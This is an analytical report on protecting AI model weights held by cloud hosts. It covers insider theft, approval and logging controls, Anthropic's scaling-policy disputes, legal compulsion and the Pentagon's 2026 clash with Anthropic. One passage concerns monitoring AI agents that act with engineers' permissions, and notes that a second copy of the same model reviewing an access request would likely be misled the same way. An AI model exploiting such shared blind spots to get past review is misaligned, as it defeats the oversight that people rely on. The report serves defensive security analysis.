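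Logging works mainly as a deterrent, because the engineer knows that the record will identify them. It deters someone with a career to protect much more than someone who plans to disappear with the weights. Most log entries are too ordinary to set off an alarm during a theft. Decoys, such as fake model weights, give a clearer signal because nobody has a legitimate reason to open them, so alarms on them should rarely be false. Anthropic (2026) included decoys in non-binding security plans from October 2024. A lab could put them in the storage it rents from a cloud provider, though they work less well against someone who already knows which files are real.

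Zero operator access is most effective against an engineer acting alone, who can then reach the weights only through the hardware or by changing the deployed software. If the host enforces code review, the engineer must deceive or recruit a colleague to change the software.

### Colluding staff

Two engineers who collude can defeat a two-person rule. Logging still helps if a separate team runs the log, as at AWS, because the engineers must then either recruit someone on that team or leave a record of what they did.

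The lab's approval protects against insiders at the cloud provider better than the provider's own approval does, because the provider's staff cannot legitimately give it. If the lab rents the machines and has turned on customer approval, insiders working together would need an accomplice at the lab, a pretext that persuades the lab to approve access, or an exception to the approval requirement, most obviously an emergency. If one of them can declare emergencies, they may not need the lab's consent, so someone outside the repair team should review every declaration.

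Under zero operator access, there are no logins to approve, so a colleague who can approve them is no help. The group instead needs accomplices who write, review or release software. Fewer people have those jobs, and each approach to an honest colleague risks exposing the plan.

### What a second approver buys

The way a host chooses its second approver matters a great deal, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose 200 engineers can request access to the machines that hold a lab's weights, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being hostile in a given year. The chance that all 200 are honest is 0.999 to the power of 200, or about 82%, so the chance that at least one is hostile is about 18%.

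Suppose also that a hostile engineer makes one attempt a year, which succeeds unless the approver refuses. The yearly chance of a theft is then the 18% multiplied by the chance that the approver lets the request through.

| Approval rule | Chance that a hostile request gets through | Yearly chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| No second approver | 100% | About 18% |
| The system assigns an approver at random; only a hostile one agrees | 0.1% | About 0.02% |
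| The requester chooses among 20 such approvers | About 2% | About 0.4% |
| An honest approver waves through 30% of requests | 30% | About 5% |

With random assignment, the theft succeeds only if the approver also happens to be hostile, which reduces the risk about a thousandfold. If the requester can instead choose among 20 approvers, the risk is about 20 times higher than with random assignment, provided the requester knows which approvers are hostile. A host can easily avoid that increase by having software pick the approver at random.

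Careless approval does far more damage. An honest approver who approves 30% of requests without proper review leaves a risk of about 5%. Vetting would not lower that risk, because the approver in this example is already loyal. Halving that share of requests would bring the risk below 3%. A host should therefore first give its approvers more time and information, and fewer requests to judge.

Assuming a single attempt is optimistic. If the engineer can try three times with different approvers, each of whom approves 30% of requests without scrutiny, the chance that one agrees rises to about 66% and the yearly risk to about 12%. Approvers therefore need to see earlier refusals, and after a refusal someone should ask why the engineer wanted access.

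Anthropic's October 2024 plans included a similar rule for its own staff. Access to weights would be temporary and require multi-party authorisation, with a written justification, a hardware device and an employee's approval for each grant. Microsoft and Google do not clearly promise a second approver for every such request by their staff, so a lab could have stricter approval rules for access to its weights than its cloud host does.

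### When the approver is not independent

The figure of 0.02% comes from multiplying the chance that the requester is hostile by the chance that the approver is. It holds only if their loyalties are independent, meaning that a hostile requester makes a hostile approver no more likely. Real conspirators' loyalties aren't independent, since they may be friends, share a grievance against the company, or have been recruited by the same outsider.

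If one hostile requester in ten got a hostile approver, instead of one in a thousand, the yearly risk would be about 1.8%, nearly a hundred times the original figure. Choosing approvers from other teams and offices makes this pairing less likely. An approver at the lab is probably even more independent, because they work for another company.

Two approvers can also make the same honest mistake. Suppose the host and the lab each have an approver who misses 30% of hostile requests. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss only 9%, and the yearly risk would fall to about 1.6%. But if both read the same ticket, a story that convinces one will often convince the other, and the risk stays closer to 5%. The lab's approver adds more protection by checking something the host's approver cannot, such as whether the lab's own monitoring shows the reported fault.

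The same problem arises with AI agents that act with an engineer's permissions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes AI systems among the insiders whose behaviour the company plans to monitor in its internal development. At a host, an agent could request access and another copy of the same model could review the request. Whatever misled the first copy would probably mislead the second, so requiring both would be little safer than relying on one. A human reviewer, or at least a different model, would be more independent. The log should also identify the agent separately from the engineer, so an investigator can tell which of them acted.

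### How misuse can go unnoticed

Misuse of access can last a long time, as it did in an incident at Anthropic's suppliers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software call a model, and then used Anthropic's models for purposes outside their assigned work.

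The route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April 2026, contained it within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day.

Nobody took any weights, and the contractors worked for the lab's suppliers, not for a host, so the case is weak evidence of how secure Amazon, Google or Microsoft is. It is relevant to how much a lab can expect from detection, because Anthropic responded quickly once it knew but found out from someone outside the company. In the earlier example, an engineer needed only 27 minutes to copy the weights, so even a response within 90 minutes of the first login would have come too late.

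### A host acting on its executives' orders

Approvers who work for the cloud provider offer little protection if its executives want the weights. Executives can choose the approvers, change the rules or have someone declare an emergency. The chance that an approver lets their request through would be close to 100%, and adding more approvers would hardly reduce it.

Customer approval offers somewhat more protection because the lab can refuse access, but the host's software has to enforce the refusal. If the lab signs approvals with a key held outside the host's systems, the host cannot later claim that the lab consented, which is useful in a lawsuit if the lab learns of the access. Logging also depends on the host, which operates the systems that produce the log and deliver it to the lab.

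Zero operator access is designed to keep out the host's staff, but executives could order a new version of the software that reads the weights. Attestation would expose the change only if somebody outside the host checked the measurements. Physical access is also a concern because NCC Group's review of Nitro did not cover physical security.

Most of the restraints on executives lie outside these procedures. A theft would break contracts and probably the law, and its discovery could drive customers away from the rest of the cloud business. Many employees might also have to take part and keep quiet. Technical controls help by increasing the number of people required, because an order that needs programmers, reviewers, a release manager and data-centre staff is more likely to leak than one that a single administrator can carry out.

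In a host-run service, the host's executives could use the copy of the weights they already have for a purpose the contract forbids, such as studying it to improve a competing model. Staff with legitimate access could do this work, and it would pass through an approval system as routine. A government could also pressure a host, and in that case the host might be legally obliged to comply.

### Habryka's charge against Anthropic

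In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that this kind of insider put Anthropic in breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 2.2, from May 2025, was in force when he published the post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*.

The dispute is about a set of safeguards called the ASL-3 Security Standard. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections with Claude Opus 4, as it explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). In version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic committed to evaluating whether its measures made it "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers it listed included criminal groups, terrorist organisations, "corporate espionage teams" and "internal employees".

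Habryka read the policy's words about corporate espionage teams literally, as including teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, because the policy made no exception for companies that host Claude. He inferred from the many cloud regions offering Claude that its weights were in large numbers of ordinary data centres. He thought Anthropic was unlikely to have access to cameras there, or to records of physical entry that the host could not alter. He therefore believed that a senior executive at a host could order physical access to a machine running Claude, and that a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty.

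He also cited Anthropic's report on confidential inference, which describes how to protect a model while it runs. He wrote that most of its recommendations were not standard practice in data centres, and he read the report as a sign that Anthropic's hosts did not fully meet them. That is reasonable but indirect evidence, since a lab might also publish such recommendations to persuade the rest of the industry to adopt measures that some of its hosts already use.

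Habryka complained that Anthropic was probably not keeping a promise it had made in writing. He did not think Anthropic was being especially reckless, and he was unsure whether good security at Anthropic was good for the world. In a postscript, which he marked as much less certain, he suggested that the new arrangement with Microsoft made matters worse because he understood Microsoft's data centres to be less secure than Amazon's or Google's.

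The policy excluded some powerful attackers, including about ten non-state groups with "state-level resourcing or backing" that can develop new attacks using unknown software flaws. Habryka argued that this exclusion did not cover the cloud providers, partly because physical access would make such attacks unnecessary and partly because too many companies have similar abilities. This part of his argument is weaker, because the largest cloud companies have more money than many governments and employ leading security researchers, so they could plausibly be among the ten. But Anthropic's staff did not rely on this exclusion when they answered him.

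### Anthropic's replies

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company had extended ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments, including clouds, and had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss particular partnerships.

His answer is consistent with a clause of version 2.2 headed "Third-party environments". Anthropic committed there to documenting how its models would meet the security criteria even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. Copies at a host therefore had to meet the same standard as copies at Anthropic. But this doesn't settle the dispute, because the standard did not cover some attackers.

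Habryka then asked whether Clinton was confident that no host could extract the weights even with an executive's support. Habryka reports that Clinton briefly replied that the policy's May 2025 update, which excluded "sophisticated insiders", addressed the concern. Clinton also made some comments off the record. On the record, he did not claim that Anthropic could stop a host's executives, only that the policy did not require it to.

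Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, took the same view of the update. He doubted that these companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft unless AI became far more capable. At current capability levels, he worried mainly about individual terrorists and small groups, and he thought security that stopped most opportunistic attackers would contain that threat.

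Habryka agreed that the scenario was unlikely but thought it plausible enough to matter. He estimated about a 50% chance that at least one of the three hosts had a corporate espionage team capable of such work, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. If one tried, he expected a scandal on the scale of Volkswagen's emissions fraud.

These are one person's guesses, and he offered no data for them. Multiplying them to get 3% would also be a mistake, because he did not say that the 6% assumed a capable team existed. Still, 6% is not a negligible chance for an event that could deprive a lab of its most valuable asset, and the host's own approval procedures would barely reduce it.

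### Who counts as an insider

Before May 2025, Anthropic explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats covered by its ASL-3 standard. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders, meaning those with "persistent access" to systems that process model weights and those who "can request time-limited access" to them.

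The description of that second group fits engineers who use a cloud provider's just-in-time access procedure. If the provider's staff count as insiders, every engineer who can request temporary access to a machine running Claude is a sophisticated insider, and the standard does not cover any of them. Otherwise, they are outside attackers, and the standard covers them unless another exclusion applies.

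Karnofsky favoured the broader meaning of "insiders" and pointed to a definition published by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. He argued that people with authorised access pose similar security problems whoever employs them. Habryka replied that everyone he had asked took the word to mean people who work at Anthropic, and he was about 75% confident that a neutral third party would agree with him. He also cited answers from AI models, which are weak evidence because the wording of the question can change them.

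The policy's text supports Habryka's reading. Anthropic attached the footnote to the words "internal employees", which would be an odd way to refer to Amazon's or Google's staff. In the changelog, Anthropic justified the exclusion by citing "the relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft". The footnote does define each kind of insider by access, not by employer, but even on that definition it is hard to call an espionage team insiders when executives have only just given it access.

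The number of people the exclusion covers depends heavily on which meaning is used. Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's definition included 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and the people he asked had expected 50 to 100. If one person in a thousand were hostile, the chance of at least one hostile person would be 5% to 10% for the smaller group and 86% to 95% for the larger. That rate is arbitrary, but Anthropic's argument that the group is too small to affect the risk much is clearly harder to defend for thousands of people.

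Karnofsky disputed the larger estimate. He thought people at Anthropic would outnumber those at its partners, because he was counting only people with authorised access to the weights themselves. The footnote refers to people with access to "systems that process model weights", a much wider group, and he said he did not know why Anthropic had worded it that way. Habryka was surprised that anyone at a host had authorised access. But in a host-run service, some of the host's staff may need access to store, load or move the model.

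Karnofsky clarified that he believed the standard did cover attacks by partners' employees who had physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, though this was not his decision and he did not know all the details. Habryka thought it unlikely that Anthropic was so well protected. They now disagreed more about whether those employees could get the weights than about the meaning of a word, and neither had published evidence that would settle the question.

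### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Habryka suggested that Anthropic make an explicit exception for major cloud providers, replace the word "insider", or at least define the term. Karnofsky said he would argue for a clarification or revision in the next version. He also doubted that the policy should include so much detail.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the previous version in February 2026. Anthropic stopped prescribing lists of controls for future models and asked instead for "strong arguments" that the risks are low. It also promised to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections. By version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, the policy contained no definition of "insider" and no clause on partners' environments. Habryka's charge relied on a list of attackers that the policy no longer includes, so nobody can repeat it in the same form, but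 removing the list doesn't make the weights any safer at a host.

The new policy discusses insiders mostly in recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. For AI that could automate the work of top research teams, Anthropic recommends that even "malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" should gain little ability to cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require controls on employees and contractors, including the AI lab's chief executive. "Other insiders" suggests a group wider than employees, but Anthropic does not mention executives at cloud providers.

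For less capable models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, the recommendation covers theft by individuals and "relatively small teams". A cloud company acting on its executives' orders is neither, so the policy seems closer to Karnofsky's view of the threat than version 2.2 was, although Anthropic does not explicitly exclude cloud hosts.

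Another recommendation could affect hosts that, like Google, develop their own models. Anthropic writes that developers bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. If Google and Anthropic both joined such a regime, Anthropic would not have to plan for attacks by Google. This makes sense if the main worry is a catastrophe caused by a reckless developer, but it would not protect Anthropic's commercial interest in keeping its weights from a competitor.

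Anthropic still requires its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, to review major contracts for consistency with that policy. These include deployment partnerships, so the officer should see Anthropic's agreements with the companies that host Claude's weights. But the policy no longer contains a specific rule about hosts to check those agreements against.

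## Legally compelled access

A government that wants a lab's weights can order the host to hand them over, and none of the three approval procedures would let the lab refuse. Legal demands do not trigger a Lockbox request to the customer. Google approves them automatically and leaves them out of its log when the law forbids notice, and AWS lists legal obligations among the exceptions to its ban on staff access. The lab's protection then depends on the limits of the law and on whether the host is technically able to comply.

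Investigators rarely demand model weights. Police investigating misuse of a model normally want the user's prompts and sign-in records. They might want the weights if a stolen model were stored in a rented account, or if they suspected the lab itself of a crime. An intelligence agency or a defence ministry is more likely to want a model for its own use, and laws written for criminal investigations are poorly suited to that purpose.

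### Warrants and subpoenas

The main US law on government access to customers' data is the Stored Communications Act, which Congress passed in 1986. Under section 2703, investigators can use a subpoena to get basic account records, such as the customer's name, payment details and connection times. More detailed records, such as activity logs, generally require a court order, and to get one the government must give specific facts showing that the records are relevant. To get the contents of stored files, investigators normally need a search warrant, which a judge grants only if there is probable cause to believe the files contain evidence of a crime.

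The act also lets the government obtain some stored contents with a subpoena or court order if it notifies the customer. In practice the large providers have insisted on a warrant, particularly since a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that the Constitution requires one for a person's emails.

The act seems to cover weights that a lab keeps on rented machines. It applies to material that a provider receives electronically from a customer and holds for them, which would include weights the lab uploads. It also applies to material created by processing what the customer sent, which would include weights the lab trains on the host's machines. The act forbids the host to give such material to the government voluntarily, except in cases such as an emergency that threatens somebody's life.

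Before they have a warrant, investigators can require the host to preserve evidence for 90 days, and can renew the request for another 90. No judge has to approve this. A host might comply by taking a snapshot of the lab's storage, which would create another copy of the weights for it to protect. The snapshot would be less risky if it stayed encrypted with a key the lab controls.

In December 2017, the Justice Department's computer crime section advised prosecutors to seek a company's data from the company rather than from its cloud provider, if this is practical and would not compromise the investigation. A lab would much prefer this, because its lawyers could then contest the demand or offer something less sensitive than the weights. But a lab could not enforce the advice in court, and the advice allows prosecutors to go to the cloud provider if they have reason to distrust the company.

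### Weights held abroad

A US warrant can cover a lab's weights even if they are stored abroad, for example in AWS's Dublin or Tokyo data centres. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires a provider subject to US jurisdiction to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control" wherever it is stored. Congress passed the act while Microsoft was fighting a warrant for emails held in Ireland.

The CLOUD Act gives providers a procedure for challenging demands that conflict with foreign law, but only if the customer is not a US person and does not live in the United States, and the foreign country has an agreement with the United States under the act. Anthropic and OpenAI are US companies, so a host could not use this procedure to protect their weights. It might still raise a conflict of laws under older court rules.

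The CLOUD Act doesn't require a provider to be able to decrypt what it holds. If the lab has the only key, the host can satisfy a demand for the weights by handing over the encrypted files, and the government has to get the key from the lab.

### Secrecy orders

A host is generally free to tell its customer about a warrant unless a court forbids it. Section 2705(b) of the Stored Communications Act lets a judge do so if there is reason to believe that notice would endanger somebody, lead to the destruction of evidence or seriously jeopardise the investigation. The judge decides how long the order lasts. Since October 2017, Justice Department policy has been to ask for no more than a year in most cases, but even a year-long order could leave a lab unaware for all that time that another copy of its weights exists.

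Microsoft, Google and AWS all say they try to redirect government demands to the customer, and notify the customer where the law allows. Under a secrecy order, only the host can contest the demand, and it must do so without input from the customer, which has the most to lose. The host may not know which files are weights or how much damage their release would do. A lab could help by stating in its contract which storage holds weights and that it wants the host to challenge any demand for them.

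### Foreign intelligence surveillance

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets the US government collect foreign intelligence from providers without a warrant for each target. The targets must be foreigners whom the government reasonably believes to be abroad. A special court approves the programme's rules each year, and the government then sends providers secret directives requiring whatever "information, facilities, or assistance" the collection needs.

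A company incorporated in the United States counts as a US person, so the government may not use section 702 to target Anthropic or OpenAI. It could target a foreign user of their models and collect that user's prompts. A French lab such as Mistral has less protection. If Mistral rented machines from a US host, the government could perhaps argue that its weights were foreign intelligence information. However, the programme is known for collecting communications, and no public ruling appears to extend it to model weights.

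Congress last passed a long renewal of section 702 in April 2024, extending it for two years. It also widened the definition of a provider to include other services with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, which could cover a company that only houses a lab's servers. Collection may have continued after the April 2026 expiry date, because yearly approvals granted before expiry can remain valid for their full term. A foreign lab would need to check what Congress has done since and whether earlier approvals still apply.

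### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is meant for obtaining goods and services, not evidence. It lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, and require companies to accept and prioritise contracts needed for national defence. Congress grants most of these powers for limited periods, so anyone relying on them has to check that they are still in force.

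President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful models report who owned and possessed the weights and how they protected them. Reporting this information is a much smaller burden than handing over the model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The Commerce Department's rules for priority orders give a lab some grounds to resist. Unless the department directs otherwise, a company may reject an order for an item it does not supply, or for one it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. A lab that sells a model's outputs but never its weights could argue that the weights fall into one of these categories. The argument would be weaker if the lab had delivered copies to cloud providers or defence contractors.

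The government could also send an order to the host. Requiring AWS to reserve chips for the military would be a fairly ordinary use of the act. An order to hand over Anthropic's files would be much harder to justify, because AWS does not sell them and probably has no right to. An order to keep running a model for the government after the lab has withdrawn its permission falls between the two. The host could physically comply, and the lab might be unable to stop it.

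### A British technical capability notice

Most legal demands cover only what a company already has. Under section 253 of the UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can instead issue a notice requiring a telecommunications operator to maintain the technical ability to help with future warrants, which can include removing encryption applied by the operator or on its behalf. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and the recipient may not reveal it without permission. The minister can also send a notice to a company outside the UK.

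The best-known notice under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act is one that Apple reportedly received in early 2025 about encrypted iCloud backups. Soon afterwards, Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British users instead of building a way to bypass it. Cloud storage probably falls within the act's broad definition of a telecommunications service, so a company hosting model weights could receive a similar notice.

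The notice doesn't itself authorise the government to take anything, so the government also needs a warrant or other authority. The wording of the notice also favours a lab that encrypts its own files, because the host did not apply that encryption. The lab has much less protection if the host manages the key for it.

### The same demand under each hosting arrangement

No court appears to have decided how the Stored Communications Act applies to a lab's weights stored with a cloud provider. The answers in the table are based on an analysis of the statute's wording and could prove wrong.

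| Arrangement | What the host holds | Probable US route | Lab's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented machines | A customer's files | Warrant under the Stored Communications Act | Customer; can object if it learns of the demand |
| Host-run service | A copy that the host uses to run its own service | Ordinary warrant or subpoena to the host | Supplier; depends on its contract for notice |
| Lab-run service on the host's machines | Probably a customer's files | Probably the same as for rented machines | Probably a customer |
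| Lab-run service on the lab's own machines | Billing and sign-in records, but no weights | Demand to the lab for the weights | Receives the demand itself |

The hardest case is a service the host runs itself, such as Bedrock. The act's rules on stored files cover what a provider holds for a customer "solely for the purpose of providing storage or computer processing services" to that customer. Bedrock's copy of Claude fits that description poorly, because AWS uses it to sell its own service and Anthropic is the supplier, not the customer.

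If the act does not apply, the weights are treated like any other files in the host's possession. Investigators could search for them under an ordinary warrant, or a grand jury could subpoena them without a judge first finding probable cause. The host could ask a court to cancel an unreasonable subpoena or to protect the trade secrets. US courts have long ordered companies to produce their own records held abroad, so storing this copy in another country would offer little protection.

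The ban on voluntary disclosure might not apply either. A government could then ask for the weights informally, and the host's contract with the lab would be the main obstacle. But secrecy orders under section 2705(b) apply only to demands made under the same act, and the ordinary grand jury secrecy rules do not bind a company that receives a subpoena. So the host might be free to warn the lab, though it would have no clear duty to do so unless the contract required it.

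The Justice Department's 2017 advice is also ambiguous about host-run services. When a lab rents machines, the lab is clearly the enterprise whose data sits in the cloud, but in a host-run service a prosecutor could regard the host as the enterprise. The purpose of the advice suggests going to the lab, because the lab's secret is at stake. However, a prosecutor who wanted to avoid the lab could follow the wording and go to the host.

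### When the host cannot comply

A company that cannot do what a court orders has a defence against contempt. A cloud host's defence is strongest when a lab rents storage from it and keeps the only decryption key elsewhere. Once the lab releases the key to run the model, the host's ability to comply depends on whether it can read the machines' memory.

AWS states in its contract that its staff have no technical means of accessing customers' data on its Nitro machines. If that is true, AWS could truthfully tell a court the same. The government could then ask the court to order AWS to build a means of access.

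US law doesn't settle whether a court can order a company to help the government access model weights. The All Writs Act of 1789 lets federal courts issue orders needed to carry out their other orders. In 1977, the Supreme Court relied on it to make a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. In 2016, a magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI get into a locked iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the government dropped the case after finding another way in. While that case was pending, a magistrate judge in New York refused to order Apple to unlock a different phone.

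AWS could argue that an order to alter Nitro would burden it more than either, because the same design protects every EC2 customer. The order would also require AWS's programmers and reviewers to help break a promise in the company's own contract. The government might answer that AWS could put the altered software on a single server, so either side could lose.

If the lab releases its key only to machines that pass attestation, altered software should fail the check. This is a useful defence against changes to the lab's own machine image. It is less reliable against changes to the layers beneath the image, because the host's hardware signs the measurements, and a host under legal compulsion might be able to make an altered system report the approved measurements.

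These arguments hardly help when the host runs the service, because the host already controls the weights. Although Mantle has no login, the host could still comply if the automation that deploys the model can also export it.

### What the hosts' figures can reveal

Microsoft, Google and AWS regularly publish counts of the government demands they receive, and Microsoft and Google count demands about business customers separately from those about consumers. AWS has said that, since it began tracking this in 2020, it has not answered any demand by giving the US government content that business or government customers stored outside the United States.

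That record is reassuring for a lab that rents machines abroad, but it doesn't cover content stored in the United States, where many copies of American labs' weights are. It also isn't clear whether AWS would count a lab's model on Bedrock as a customer's content. None of the companies reports model weights as a separate category.

National security demands are even harder to count. US law lets a company report them only in broad bands, such as 0 to 499, so a host that received a single directive for a model could report the same band as one that received none. A lab would learn more if its contract required the host to report each demand for the lab's weights as soon as the law allows.

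### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

In February 2026, the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. The department had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms since March 2025. It wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and Anthropic would not drop those two restrictions.

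On 24 February, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from military work, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions.

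Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the two threats contradictory because one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) understood the second threat as forcing "the safeguards' removal". Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) described the second threat as forcing the company to provide unlimited use of Claude.

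Neither account mentions a demand for the weights. The department had little need for them because its contractors' platforms already ran the model, so it lacked only permission. Requiring Anthropic to lift a contractual restriction would also demand less than requiring it to retrain the model to remove its refusals. Anthropic could have argued that a retrained Claude was a product it did not supply. The department did not carry out its threat, so the courts never had to decide how far the act reaches.

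It carried out the other one. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", but directed Anthropic to keep serving his department for up to six months.

Hegseth's ban, read literally, would have applied to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which host Claude and sell to the US military. Each would have had to choose between the two. The formal letter that arrived on 4 March was narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei read it as covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. The district court later held that the wider ban exceeded Hegseth's authority.

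If it had taken effect, the three hosts would still have held the weights of a company they could no longer deal with. A lab's contract should therefore specify what happens to its weights if a government orders the host to cut ties, including who deletes them and how the host proves the deletion.

### Who controlled the deployed copy

The department justified the designation by claiming that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivering it. In a March court filing seen by AFP and quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *US govt says Anthropic AI an 'unacceptable risk' to military* (2026), the government warned that the company might disable the model or change its behaviour before or during military operations.

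Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, denied in a court declaration that the company had any "back door or remote 'kill switch'" or that its staff could log in to a department system to change or disable a model, according to AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026), which relayed a report by WIRED. AIChief's *Pentagon Anthropic nearly aligned court filing reveals* adds that he described an "air-gapped" system, cut off from outside networks and managed by a third-party contractor.

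Ramasamy also said that Anthropic could provide an update only if both the government and its cloud provider, which he did not name but was AWS, approved it, AI News reported. The court's account differs slightly. It found that cloud providers and the department each test a new Claude model before it is approved for operational use, but did not specify whether the cloud provider can veto the model. In both accounts, the cloud provider helps check what Anthropic delivers, but no published procedure gives Anthropic a comparable role in checking how the provider handles Anthropic's weights.

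Anthropic had an obvious interest in this account, but the government did not rebut the evidence. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic only supplied the model to the department or a main contractor. Once the model was deployed, Anthropic could not access, alter or shut it down, and it could not see the department's prompts. Updating the model required training a new one to replace it completely. Claude Gov recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic could not see those either.

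These facts rebutted the charge of sabotage, but they also mean Anthropic had very little control over its own weights. If someone in that system copied them, Anthropic would have to rely on the contractor, the cloud provider or the department to notice and tell it. If the department kept using the model after the contract ended, Anthropic could sue but could not switch it off. The court also described the restrictions on use as a contractual limit that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce.

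These findings concern the government's deployment and may not apply to Claude on the commercial clouds. The commercial version has safeguards that can detect harmful use as it happens and sometimes intervene. Where Anthropic runs the service itself, it can also stop the service.

The government told the court in March that it was working with cloud providers to reduce the risks it saw in existing Claude deployments, according to LLMBase's *Anthropic Claude Sabotage Claims Disputed in Court Filing* (2026). A provider in that position serves both the government, which wants it to keep the lab out, and the lab, which needs it to keep everyone else from copying the weights.

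### Two courts, two statutes

By the summer, the government had largely abandoned the claim that Anthropic had access to deployed models. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Instead, it said it did not trust Anthropic and argued that the company might secretly change a model before delivering it. At a hearing in May, the government's lawyer Sharon Swingle also raised the possibility of "new red lines", as Axios reported in *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

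On 27 August, the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. It also found that the designation failed under the statute Hegseth had cited, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The judge treated the threat to use the Defense Production Act as evidence that the government did not really see Anthropic as a saboteur.

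The department had made a parallel designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one. The Act's definition of a supply chain risk includes the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product's design or operation. As National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains, the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation in this sense, whatever the motive.

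ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with the California decision because it concerned a different statute. The department can therefore continue to remove Claude and bar contractors from using it on department work, but the ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

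The appeals court's reasoning depends on the one form of control a lab keeps after it hands over a copy, which is whatever it trained into the model beforehand. Further training can remove that control, but a contractor's system may let its users run the model without giving them access to the files. A lab that supplies a government through a host should therefore ask for a contract that denies users access to the files and requires the host to report any attempt to get around that restriction.

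## What an approval procedure written for weights would contain

A contract between a lab and its host could close many of the gaps in the procedures described so far. No standard appears to provide wording for such a contract, but since 2024 researchers and industry bodies have recommended most of what it would contain. Their recommendations are mainly about labs' own staff, so a lab has to adapt them to the host's staff.

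### What the published recommendations ask for

Much of this work builds on *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report from a US research institute that defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL5 might stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Insiders first count as a threat at SL3.

At SL3, RAND recommends that at least two people approve each change to sensitive code, and that several, including a senior executive, approve each full copy of the weights. At SL4, even two people together should not be able to physically access the machines without further approval.

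*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) also requires two people to authorise operations on weights. At least one must be a "custodian", who holds the highest of five clearance grades. Thiergart and colleagues wrote this draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with labs and data-centre operators. They consider the second person particularly important because private companies' vetting may miss a sophisticated insider. A lab that applies the rule at a host should insist on its own employee as custodian, since two people at the host could collude.

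The recommendations differ more on third-party hosts. RAND's SL3 allows no third-party service to access the weights, which seems to rule out a host-run service such as Bedrock. But SL3 permits cloud storage if the network is dedicated to sensitive data and no other organisation shares the machines. Together, these rules seem to let a host supply the machines but not run a service that reads the weights. RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not meet SL4, because the lab's hardware would need at least a separate room.

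The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, is the closest match to a host-run service. It recommends a licence that extends the developer's security controls to the distributor's environment, and access rules that clearly separate the two companies' roles. A licence would still have to specify which controls apply and who checks them.

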